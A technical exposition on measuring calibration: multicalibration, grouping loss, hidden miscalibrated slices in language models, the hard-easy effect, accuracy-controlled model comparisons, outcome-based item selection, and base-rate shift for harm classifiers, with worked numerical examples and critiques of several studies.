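One remedy is to measure calibration separately in groups that matter. Calibration within groups means that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in each of a few named groups, such as men and women or the subjects in an exam. This exposes the cancellation in the example if the evaluator has labelled the questions as easy or hard, but errors can still cancel within a named group in the same way.

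*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how pooling can harm people. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. These probabilities are calibrated within the community, but members who are very likely to repay still don't get loans. In the paper's starkest example, an event is certain for half of a group and impossible for the other half. A system that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 is calibrated on the group, but its prediction for each member is off by 0.5.

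Their stricter standard, multicalibration, covers a collection of groups, which can overlap, and has a tolerance α. A system is α-calibrated on a group if we can set aside at most a fraction α of the members so that, for every stated probability v, the average true probability among the remaining members who get v is within α of v. The system is α-multicalibrated on the collection if it is α-calibrated on every group in it.

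The collection of groups can be very large. Fixing the values of four out of 20 yes/no attributes, for example, gives 77,520 possible groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with any predictions and looks for a group and a stated probability where the average outcome is too far from that probability. It shifts those predictions and repeats until it finds no more such cases. The number of labelled examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, as long as no group is too small. It grows much faster with precision, and halving α multiplies their bound on the number of examples by about 45.

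### Grouping loss

Both of these standards need a list of groups. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, instead measure how much the true probabilities vary among items with the same stated probability. They call this the grouping loss. Let S be an item's stated probability and Q the true probability given everything about the item. Let C be the average of Q over all items with the same S. The expected Brier score is then

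E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[ Q(1 − Q) ]

The first term is the reliability term from Murphy's split, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. The second and third terms add up to Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term. Grouping loss is therefore the extra resolution that a better system could have had.

In the running example, suppose all questions of one kind are equally likely to get a right answer. Here are three versions of the model:

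| Confidence on easy and hard | Pooled error | Error in each group | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.76 and 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model with confidences of 0.76 and 0.74 already separates the two kinds, so recalibration could correct it by replacing 0.76 with 0.90 and 0.74 with 0.60. Recalibration can't help the model whose confidence is always 0.75, because equal confidences all get the same new value.

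Grouping loss can also remain when the model is calibrated on every named group. Suppose the hard questions are of two equally common types, and the model gets 40% of one and 80% of the other right. A model that states 0.60 on all of them is still calibrated on hard questions as a whole, but its grouping loss is 0.02. It fails multicalibration only if the collection of groups includes the two types.

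Binning makes some miscalibration look like grouping loss. With ten bins, predictions of 0.76 and 0.74 fall in the same bin, so the calibration term drops from 0.0196 to 0 and the grouping loss rises from 0 to 0.0225. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning never lowers the grouping loss, and they subtract an estimate of the amount it adds.

#### Estimating it

Nobody observes Q, so they estimate a lower bound. They put items with similar confidence in a bin and fit a decision tree to half of them, which divides the bin into regions where accuracy differs. On the other half, they measure how much accuracy varies between the regions. If region j has n_j of the bin's n items and accuracy μ_j, and the whole bin has accuracy c, the estimate before the correction for binning is

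Σ_j (n_j/n)(μ_j − c)² − [ Σ_j (n_j/n) μ_j(1 − μ_j)/(n_j − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1) ]

The bracketed term corrects for sampling noise. With two regions of 100 answers each, 90% and 60% right, it lowers the estimate from 0.0225 to 0.0218. With only 10 answers in each region, it lowers the estimate to 0.0140. The result is a lower bound because it leaves out any variation within a region.

Most of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet showed substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. After recalibration, one classifier looked calibrated overall on these images but was strongly overconfident on some of them and underconfident on the rest. The classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on five topics it had not trained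 on, but no sign of it on five topics it had. Pooled calibration scores may therefore be least reliable on unfamiliar material, where people most need to know whether to trust a model.

### Searching for groups nobody has named

An evaluator can only check groups that someone has thought of. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for other groups automatically. They subtract the stated confidence from the outcome for each item, then average the differences over similar items. The average is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident.

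The hard part is deciding which questions are similar. A small neural network takes a language model's internal activity on a question and assigns the question a position in a new space. The estimate for each question is a weighted average of the differences between confidence and correctness around it, with closer questions counting more. Training makes the squared estimates as large as possible. When questions on which the model is overconfident are close to questions on which it is underconfident, the differences cancel and the estimates are near zero, so training moves these questions apart. Taken too far, this would isolate every question and fit noise, so training also penalizes questions with too few close neighbours.

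They first tried the method on 10,000 artificial items in three clusters. In one cluster, the stated probabilities were right. In the other two, the true log-odds were 1 lower and 1 higher than stated, so events with a stated probability of 0.5 happened 27% and 73% of the time, respectively. The pooled reliability diagram still looked nearly perfect. Without using the cluster labels, the method produced estimates that correlated at 0.95 with the true gaps. It was less dependable when the gaps were small. In one such test, the settings it selected gave a correlation 0.56 lower than the best available settings did.

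They then applied it to 12 language models on four datasets. Three are multiple-choice exams, and in the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. For each of the 48 pairings of model and dataset, they sorted the test items with an estimated gap larger than 0.05 into an overconfident slice and an underconfident slice. In 18 pairings, the smoothed ECE of the worse slice was at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test.

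The paper doesn't make clear how many questions this affects. Its main text says that the worst slice held 41% of the test items on average in those 18 pairings, but the sizes in its detailed table average about 26%. In that table, one of the largest gaps (0.110) comes from a slice with 0.7% of its test set, which would be about eight questions.

A search for bad slices will find some even in noise, so they repeated it 20 times with shuffled outcomes in the training data for six of the pairings:

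| Dataset and model | Excess error in worst slice | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |

The real excess is clearly larger in all six, which is good evidence that these models have hidden groups. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose the six because the method had already found a lot of variation in them. The 0.063 for Qwen3-8B also shows that an excess of 0.06 isn't convincing by itself.

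Shuffling is also an imperfect check. It breaks the link between confidence and correctness, so very confident answers look overconfident in the shuffled data, and the search can find them by confidence alone. A better check would keep each item's confidence and draw a new outcome for it, using the accuracy observed at that confidence as the probability of being correct. This would remove the hidden groups but keep the pooled miscalibration.

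### An audit of 1,248 subgroups

Checking many named groups also has problems. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited models that predict 16 diseases in artificial patients. It divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and race, and by three combinations of these, which gave 78 subgroups for each disease, or 1,248 in all.

The mean ECE was 0.069 with ten equal-width bins and 0.076 with ten equal-mass bins, and the two binning rules ranked the subgroups almost identically. The error in each subgroup's worst bin averaged 0.341, about five times the ECE. Roy and colleagues conclude that the worst part of the scale is badly wrong even where the ECE looks acceptable.

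The subgroups are too small to support that conclusion. Their median size is 308 patients, and the smallest has 30. With 308 patients in ten equal bins and a base rate of 25%, a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected ECE of up to 0.06, so noise may explain most of the reported average. The worst-bin figure is even less reliable because it includes any bin with at least one patient. If a bin holds one patient with a stated risk of 0.65, its error is 0.35 or 0.65, however good the model is.

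The audit doesn't correct its calibration figures for noise. Because the patients were artificial, Roy and colleagues could have generated many more to find the true errors. The results show how an audit of many small groups can report large calibration errors whether or not the model is miscalibrated.

### The objection that every model fails somewhere

A sceptic could argue that any model looks miscalibrated in some slice, so finding one means nothing. This is certainly true if the slice is chosen by whether the answers were right. If a model states 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, its accuracy on the questions it got wrong is still 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a similar example, in which a forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight. The forecast was off by 0.8 on the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days beforehand.

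Small groups also get worse calibration scores by chance, which can make a model look unfair to a minority. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that a skin-image classifier seemed better calibrated for light-skinned people than for dark-skinned people, but the difference was an artifact of the groups' unequal sizes.

These are good reasons to distrust a casual search for bad slices, but a search can be done properly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only on groups that are large enough and identifiable from the information available before the outcome. This rules out a group such as "the questions the model got wrong". Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolkit for testing medical models, also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. An automatic search can meet this standard if it finds slices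 in one part of the data and measures their error in another, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do.

#### Correcting for group size

The evaluator also has to correct for noise before comparing groups. Suppose a model states 0.75 and has a true gap of 0.03 in two groups, one with 2,000 items and one with 100. The average measured gap is 0.030 in the large group and about 0.042 in the small one. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) suggest working backwards from the measured gap to the true gap that would produce it on average, in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. For the small group, a measured gap of 0.042 becomes 0.03, and anything below about 0.035 becomes 0, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured gap of about 0.035. In their simulations, a version that shrinks the whole calibration curve by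 a single factor removed the most bias.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, build the correction into a single score for many groups. For each group k they compute D_k, the range of the cumulative differences described earlier. They divide it by σ_k, the standard deviation that chance would give a perfectly calibrated system, and take the largest result:

M = max_k ( D_k × σ_0 / σ_k )

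Here σ_0 is the same standard deviation computed over the whole test, which puts M on the scale of an ordinary calibration error. Suppose a model states 0.75 on all 10,000 items of a test. A group of 100 with a range of 0.10 contributes 0.010, and a group of 2,500 with a range of 0.05 contributes 0.025. The larger group counts for more because its range is much less likely to arise by chance. Guy and colleagues found that the score was mostly noise without this adjustment.

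#### Correcting for the number of groups

Testing many groups creates false alarms even when each test is sound. If a perfectly calibrated model is given 20 independent tests at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They also limit the number of tests by comparing each group with only one other. For example, they compare women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out young men and older women.

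Another option is to run a single test for the whole search, using the simulation test described earlier with M in place of the ECE. Each simulation repeats the whole search, so the result accounts for the number of groups and their overlap. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) also tests whether any subgroup is poorly calibrated, while limiting the false alarm rate.

These corrections address the objection, but they make real miscalibration harder to detect. With 20 groups, a group of 100 items with a stated confidence of 0.75 needs a gap of about 0.13 between confidence and accuracy to be significant under Holm–Bonferroni, if no other group has a smaller p-value. An even chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 would require about 690 items. A small group that passes may still be badly calibrated, so evaluators should report each group's result with the smallest gap they could have detected.

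## Question difficulty and accuracy

People and language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. This pattern comes partly from the person or model and partly from arithmetic, because researchers usually measure difficulty by accuracy, which they also subtract from confidence to calculate overconfidence.

### The hard-easy effect in people

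Psychologists usually study confidence with two-option questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. Participants pick an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Overconfidence is the mean confidence minus the share of right answers. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident where they got more. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. Many psychologists blamed the overconfidence on flaws in thinking, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports the chosen answer.

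In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting attributed overconfidence to the way quiz questions are chosen. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they include too many questions where a sensible rule of thumb fails. For example, Rome is farther north than New York, even though New York has colder winters. Someone whose confidence matches how well such rules work in general will look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions. The remedy is to define a population, such as all large German cities, and draw the questions from it at random. Participants were overconfident on ordinary quiz questions, where they got 53% right, but not on the city questions, where they got 72% right.

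Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were simply easier. They asked people to compare US states by population, voting rate and level of education. Participants got 68%, 51% and 49% right, respectively, and were overconfident even though these weren't trick questions.

Comparing one easy random set of questions with one hard quiz can't show whether selection or difficulty causes overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, therefore reviewed all the results from two-option general knowledge questions available to them by June 1998. They counted a set as representative only if the study described a population and random sampling from it, and counted every other set as selected.

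| | Selected sets (95) | Representative sets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring direction | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People were equally confident on selected and representative question sets, but they got fewer of the selected questions right. To answer Griffin and Tversky, Juslin and colleagues also compared sets of equal difficulty. They matched the 12 representative sets on which people got less than 70% right with 29 selected sets of the same accuracy. Participants got 65% right in both groups, but overconfidence was 0.10 on the selected sets and 0.05 on the representative ones.

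So difficulty seems to explain part of the difference but not all of it. Twelve sets is a small number, and matching on accuracy includes some representative sets partly because participants happened to do badly on them, which also makes those participants look more overconfident. As Juslin and colleagues point out, this works against their conclusion, so the real effect of selection may be larger.

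### An effect that appears without any bias

Random errors in stating confidence are enough to produce a hard-easy effect. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only err upwards, and someone who is certain can only err downwards. These errors therefore cause overconfidence on very hard questions and underconfidence on very easy ones, switching from one to the other near 75%, the middle of the scale. A similar limit applies to language models. GPT-4o got 2.7% of *Humanity's Last Exam* right, so it couldn't have been underconfident on that test by more than 2.7 percentage points on average.

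Luck has a similar effect. Suppose someone states 75% on every question and is right 75% of the time in the long run. On tests of 20 questions, the number of right answers varies with a standard deviation of about two, even if the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions stay the same. A test with 13 right answers looks hard and the person looks overconfident by 0.10, while a test with 17 looks easy and the person looks underconfident by 0.10.

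In 2009 Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the mean confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across many tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between accuracy (d) and overconfidence (f − d, where f is mean confidence), so it appears whenever cov(d, f) is smaller than var(d). Since a correlation can't exceed 1, this happens whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Mean confidence nearly always varies less, because accuracy is an average of zeros and ones, while confidence is an average of less extreme numbers.

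A perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect too. If each stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, then d = f + ε, where ε is the luck of that particular test. Overconfidence is −ε, so after a lucky test, the questions look easy and the judge looks underconfident. Someone who states confidences without reading the questions also shows the effect, with cov(d, f) equal to zero.

Merkle then adds random error to the stated confidences. If all tests draw their questions from the same pool, the effect still appears as long as

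σ² < E[ t(1 − t) ]

where σ² is the variance of the error and t is the true chance of being right on a question. If t is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of σ² for people are between 0.015 and 0.03, far below the limit. Merkle concludes that the effect says nothing about how good a judge is or how people form their confidence.

This is right about the direction of the effect, but its size can still be informative. When all the questions come from one pool, the tests differ only by luck. With t spread evenly as before, a regression of overconfidence on accuracy then has a slope of −0.89 for a perfectly calibrated judge, however long the tests are. If the tests really differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in their true accuracy, and the judge's confidence reflects this, the slope is about −0.25 with 50 questions per test and −0.02 with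 1,000, so luck can't produce a steep slope across long tests of this kind.

In 1999, Klayman, Soll and colleagues removed the effect of luck by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. When Juslin and colleagues applied this method to 17 of their own representative data sets, the slope went from −0.63 to −0.42. Correcting instead for slips at the ends of the scale gave −0.41, and applying both corrections gave −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.07. A modest real effect may therefore remain, but Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when the corrections are combined.

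Anyone who plots a language model's overconfidence against its accuracy by topic should split the questions in the same way. Otherwise, with 20 questions per topic, the plot will slope downwards even for a perfectly calibrated model.

### Comparing models with different accuracy

The same algebra applies to comparisons between models. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Of two such models, the more accurate one has a lower ECE unless its mean confidence is higher by at least as much as its accuracy is.

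Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this makes ordinary comparisons unfair. In their simplest case, a model states the same confidence q on every answer and is right on a share a of them. Then

ECE = | a − q |  and  Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models both give every answer a confidence of 0.9, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The more accurate model scores better on both measures, even though the two models assign confidence in the same way.

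The study compared eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions. In some pairs the models differed in size, and in others the same model answered with more or less reasoning. Confidence was measured by the number the model stated, the probability it assigned to "True", and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE.

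Their remedy, called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), compares two models in three ways:

- Instance-aligned: keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution-aligned: keep all the answers, but reweight those of the more accurate model until its accuracy equals the other's. To go from accuracy a to accuracy b, each right answer gets a weight of b/a and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − b)/(1 − a).
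- Candidate-aligned: put both models' answers to each question in a pool, and have both models rate every answer in it.

A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better ordinary score has the worse score after matching. For pairs that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the score, the matching method and the confidence measure. The 53% is 8 of 15 comparisons (three pairs on five question sets). For pairs that differed in reasoning, the rate reached 65%, with candidate alignment and confidence from repeated samples.

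Many of these reversals are too small to be reliable. At least one form of matching reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, question set and confidence measure. Only 31 combinations had a reversal in which the 95% intervals for both the original lead and the reversed lead excluded zero. That is still about a quarter of the 120, so chance alone doesn't explain them.

### Equal confidence is not equal calibration

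In the example with two models that always state 0.9, the first model's lower ECE is fair because that model is better calibrated. It answers 80% of questions correctly and the second answers 60%, so someone who relies on the stated 90% is off by 10 percentage points with the first model and by 30 with the second. This holds even though the first model is better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

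Higher accuracy can increase the ECE. If two models state 0.6 confidence on every question, and one is right 65% of the time and the other 90%, the more accurate model has an ECE of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the other. Yang and colleagues' proof that higher accuracy can't increase the ECE applies only to models that are overconfident in every bin.

The correlation of −0.67 is a hard-easy effect between models. Under Merkle's formula, overconfident models would be expected to show such a correlation if their confidence varies less than their accuracy. Chance contributes little here, because the question sets have between 198 and 2,841 questions and some of the accuracy differences are around 30 percentage points. The likely explanation is that confidence doesn't fall enough from the more accurate models to the less accurate ones, which is a form of miscalibration.

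Yang and colleagues are right about the narrower point that a larger model's lower ECE doesn't show that it is better at recognizing its own mistakes. It may state the same confidence as a smaller model and make fewer mistakes. But their two methods that match on correctness don't measure this ability cleanly, because they select on the outcome.

#### Reweighting a perfectly calibrated model

A model that states 0.9 confidence on half of its answers and 0.5 on the other half, and is right at exactly those rates, has an accuracy of 70% and a calibration error of zero. Distribution alignment compares it with a model that is right half the time by giving each right answer a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each wrong answer a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67.

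| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Share after weighting | Accuracy after weighting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The weighted ECE is 0.40 × 0.11 + 0.60 × 0.20, or about 0.16. The model now looks overconfident at both levels, but only because the weighting counts its wrong answers more heavily.

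This alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the less accurate model gives a confidence of 0.6 on every question and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.10. Before matching, the more accurate model ranks higher because it is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. After matching, it ranks lower because its ECE rises to 0.16 while the other model's stays at 0.10. To get a weighted ECE of zero, it would have to give a confidence of 0.79 where it is right 90% of the time and 0.30 where it is right 50% of the time. Its true calibration error would then be 0.15, so the more accurate model gets a better score under this method by being underconfident.

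Harder questions would lower the model's accuracy without this side effect. If the test included only questions on which the model states a confidence of 0.5, its accuracy would be 50% and its ECE would still be zero. Yang and colleagues say their weighting assumes that the confidences among right answers, and among wrong answers, stay comparable when accuracy changes. A calibrated model violates this assumption. On the original test, 64% of its right answers have a confidence of 0.9, but on the harder test none do. The assumption is more plausible when the outcome exists before the prediction, as when a disease causes the symptoms that a classifier takes as input.

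The distortion grows with the difference in accuracy. Matching the same model to an accuracy of 60% instead of 50% gives a weighted ECE of about 0.08. Yang and colleagues found that reversals were much more common when two models differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. This pattern fits their view that accuracy distorts ordinary scores, but it would also appear if the matching itself caused many of the reversals.

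#### Keeping only shared outcomes

Instance alignment has the same problem, but can favour the opposite model. Suppose model A states 0.9 confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. Model B states 0.6 on each of the same questions and gets 60 right, all of which A also got right. Both are perfectly calibrated. The method keeps only the 60 questions that both got right and the 10 that both got wrong, so both models' accuracy on those 70 is 86%. A now looks overconfident by 0.04, and B looks underconfident by 0.26.

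Distribution alignment would instead give A an ECE of 0.30 and B an ECE of 0. The two methods therefore rank the models in opposite orders, even though both models are perfectly calibrated. In 79% of cases in the actual experiments, the methods agreed on whether the ranking had reversed. Yang and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that a conclusion is stable, but it is weak confirmation because both methods select on correctness and can share the resulting error.

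#### Rating the same answers

Candidate alignment avoids this problem because both models rate the same answers, and every answer in the pool counts, whether right or wrong. But it measures a different skill, since many of the answers a model rates come from the other model.

The choice of method makes a large difference for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The 7-billion-parameter model got 41.4% right and the 72-billion-parameter model got 71.7% right. These are the ECEs of their stated confidences:

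| Comparison | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| All of each model's own answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model loses its lead under both methods that select on correctness, but keeps most of it when the two models rate the same answers. The pattern is similar for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, FreshQA (questions about current facts) and GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions). With stated confidence, the larger model had the lower ordinary ECE in all six comparisons. It stayed ahead in all six under candidate alignment, but under distribution alignment it fell behind in three and tied in one.

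In the third family, GPT-OSS, candidate alignment moved the lead from the larger model to the smaller one on FreshQA, and from the smaller to the larger on GPQA Diamond. The 65% reversal rate for reasoning also comes from candidate alignment, so selection on the outcome can't explain it. This rate shows that a ranking can depend on whether models rate only their own answers or a shared pool.

Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and treat candidate alignment as a diagnostic tool. The examples above favour the opposite choice.

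### What matched scores can still diagnose

Matching on correctness lets an evaluator study mistakes by comparing how confident two models were on questions that both got wrong. This matters where confident errors do harm, and using the same questions for both models makes the comparison fairer. Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence was often near the top of the scale even on such questions, while confidence based on repeated samples was less extreme.

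But high confidence on wrong answers isn't always a sign of miscalibration, because a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes too. If it states confidences c_i, the expected average confidence on its wrong answers is approximately

Σ c_i(1 − c_i) / Σ (1 − c_i)

For the model that states 0.9 and 0.5 equally often, this is (0.09 + 0.25)/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.57. An observed average of 0.80 would therefore be evidence of overconfidence, but 0.57 would not. The evaluator can calculate this benchmark from the stated confidences alone.

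The weighted scores also show how well calibrated a model would be if it made more mistakes while its confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stayed the same. This is a useful stress test for a model that may not detect when questions get harder. It is better to report these scores as a hypothetical than as the model's calibration corrected for accuracy.

### Selecting items before the outcome

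Selecting questions by their outcome also distorts scores outside language model comparisons. Suppose a flood has a 2% chance on each day, and one forecaster always states 2% while another always states 50%. If an evaluator scores only the days with floods, the first has a Brier score of 0.96 and the second 0.25, so the second appears better because lower is better. Over all days, their expected scores are 0.02 and 0.25. In 2017, Lerch and colleagues described how testing forecasters only on disasters that happened favours those who exaggerate the risk.

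Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking language models about simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, such as a city-building game, give the model a written report on its state, and ask about later events. They then run the simulation forward 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. They treat the share of runs in which an event happens as its true probability, q, and define a rare-event question as one with q above 0 and at most 0.05. No single outcome decides whether a question is included, and a model that states q gets the best possible expected score.

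Outcomes can still affect which events are selected. In the city game, 826 of 3,000 questions concerned an event that never happened in 1,000 runs, and Lee and colleagues excluded these from the set of rare events. But an event with a true probability of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of never happening in 1,000 runs, so some very rare events are included or excluded by chance. Lee and colleagues also varied the 5% upper limit between 1% and 6%, and the correlation between the models' scores on rare events and their general capability stayed between 0.71 and 0.76.

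#### What the forecaster could have known

Selecting questions by their true probability can still make a calibrated forecaster look biased if the forecaster has less information than the simulator. Suppose two games have identical written reports, but the full game state makes the probability of a war 2% in one and 38% in the other. A forecaster who sees only the reports should state 20% for both. On a test of rare events, which includes only the first game, this forecaster seems to overstate the risk by 18 percentage points.

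This probably explains some of the errors in the strategy game FreeCiv. On rare events with a mean true probability of 0.02, the 24 language models' forecasts averaged 0.21. A simple baseline, the average probability for similar questions in other games, was also too high, at 0.17. Both were too low on a group of near-certain events. Lee and colleagues note that some of the models' errors may come from missing information, and that a plot that groups questions by true probability doesn't itself measure calibration.

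The safe rule is to select items by what the forecaster knows before answering, such as the topic, the length of the question, the time until the event or the stated confidence itself. Let Z be any such information. A forecaster who makes full use of it satisfies

P(Y = 1 | f, Z) = f

so the stated probabilities remain calibrated in every subset that Z defines. If the forecaster ignored Z, a subset may show miscalibration, but this is then a real fault that better use of the information could fix.

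An evaluator can sort questions for language models by exam level, by how many people answer them correctly, or by the results of models outside the comparison. The tested model may not have the last two measures, so any miscalibration may partly reflect missing information, as in the simulated games. But neither measure depends on the tested model's own answers, so a question doesn't count as hard just because that model happened to get it wrong.

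Filtering by other models' failures also changes what kind of question is on the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* chose its questions based on the wrong answers of a particular set of models. For a later model, the test is more like the quizzes that Gigerenzer and colleagues criticized, because its questions overrepresent cases where what models have learned leads to a wrong answer. A new model with similar training may share those weaknesses.

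### Recalibration at one difficulty level can fail at another

A developer can correct an overconfident model by lowering its confidence, but the right correction depends on the difficulty of the questions. In the human data reviewed by Juslin and colleagues, subtracting 0.09 from every confidence would remove the average overconfidence on the selected sets. On the representative sets, where overconfidence was only 0.01, the same correction would make people underconfident by 0.08.

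The differences are larger for language models. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had these results with stated confidence:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.189 |
| FreshQA | 0.493 | 0.329 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.399 | 0.455 |

If a developer lowered every confidence by 0.19 to suit TriviaQA, there would still be calibration errors of at least about 0.14 on FreshQA and 0.27 on GPQA Diamond. These question sets also differ in topic and format, so difficulty may not be the only reason the errors differ.

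In FreeCiv, forecasts for rare events and for medium-probability events even need opposite corrections. The language models' forecasts averaged 0.21 on rare events, where the mean true probability was 0.02, and 0.31 on medium-probability events, where it was 0.50. A correction fitted to the rare events would lower the forecasts, making those for medium-probability events worse. The models with the lowest forecasts on rare events also tended to have the lowest on medium-probability events, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The models that beat the baseline on rare events were the ones that forecast lowest overall, which made them less accurate on medium-probability events.

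Temperature scaling has the same limitation. For a single confidence p, it divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same factor for every question. If a developer fits this factor on medium-difficulty questions, where a model states 0.90 and is right 80% of the time, the factor is 1.58.

| Questions | Stated | Accuracy | Gap before | Recalibrated | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
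| Medium | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.71 | +0.21 |

The correction is perfect on the medium questions and helps somewhat on the hard ones, but it makes calibration worse on the easy ones. Fitting the factor on the hard questions would be no better, because only an infinitely large factor turns 0.80 into 0.50, and it would also turn every other confidence into 0.50. The model would then be underconfident by 0.47 on easy questions.

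In this example, a more flexible method could correct all three levels, because the model states a different confidence at each. If it stated 0.90 at every level, the developer would need some other sign of difficulty available before the answer is checked, such as the topic or the disagreement among repeated samples. Without one, the best correction is an average over the questions used to fit it, so those questions should have the same mix of difficulty as the ones the model will face in use.

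## Base rates and class imbalance

The base rate of a yes/no event, such as a chatbot request being harmful, depends on where the data come from. Harmful requests may make up half of a test set but only one in a thousand requests in everyday use. A classifier that is calibrated on the test set can therefore be badly miscalibrated in everyday use. The usual scores are also hard to interpret when events are rare.

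### Why calibration does not carry over

Suppose a harm classifier outputs only 0.9 or 0.1. It outputs 0.9 for 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, both in a balanced test and in everyday use.

| | Harmful requests given 0.9 | Harmless requests given 0.9 | Share harmful at 0.9 | Share harmful at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
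| Use: 1,000 harmful, 999,000 harmless | 900 | 99,900 | 0.0089 | 0.0001 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the test, but its true calibration error in everyday use is 0.18. It handles each kind of request the same way in both settings, but harmless requests are so much more common in everyday use that the 10% of them it gets wrong far outnumber the harmful requests. A better classifier would have the same problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a classifier that outputs the true probabilities on its original data needs correcting when the base rate changes.

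The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. If π is the base rate, the odds that an item with stated probability s has outcome 1 are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [ P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0) ] × π/(1 − π)

The fraction in square brackets compares how often the classifier states s for each class. If it stays the same when the base rate changes from π to π′, only the last factor changes, so

new odds = stated odds × [ π′/(1 − π′) ] / [ π/(1 − π) ]

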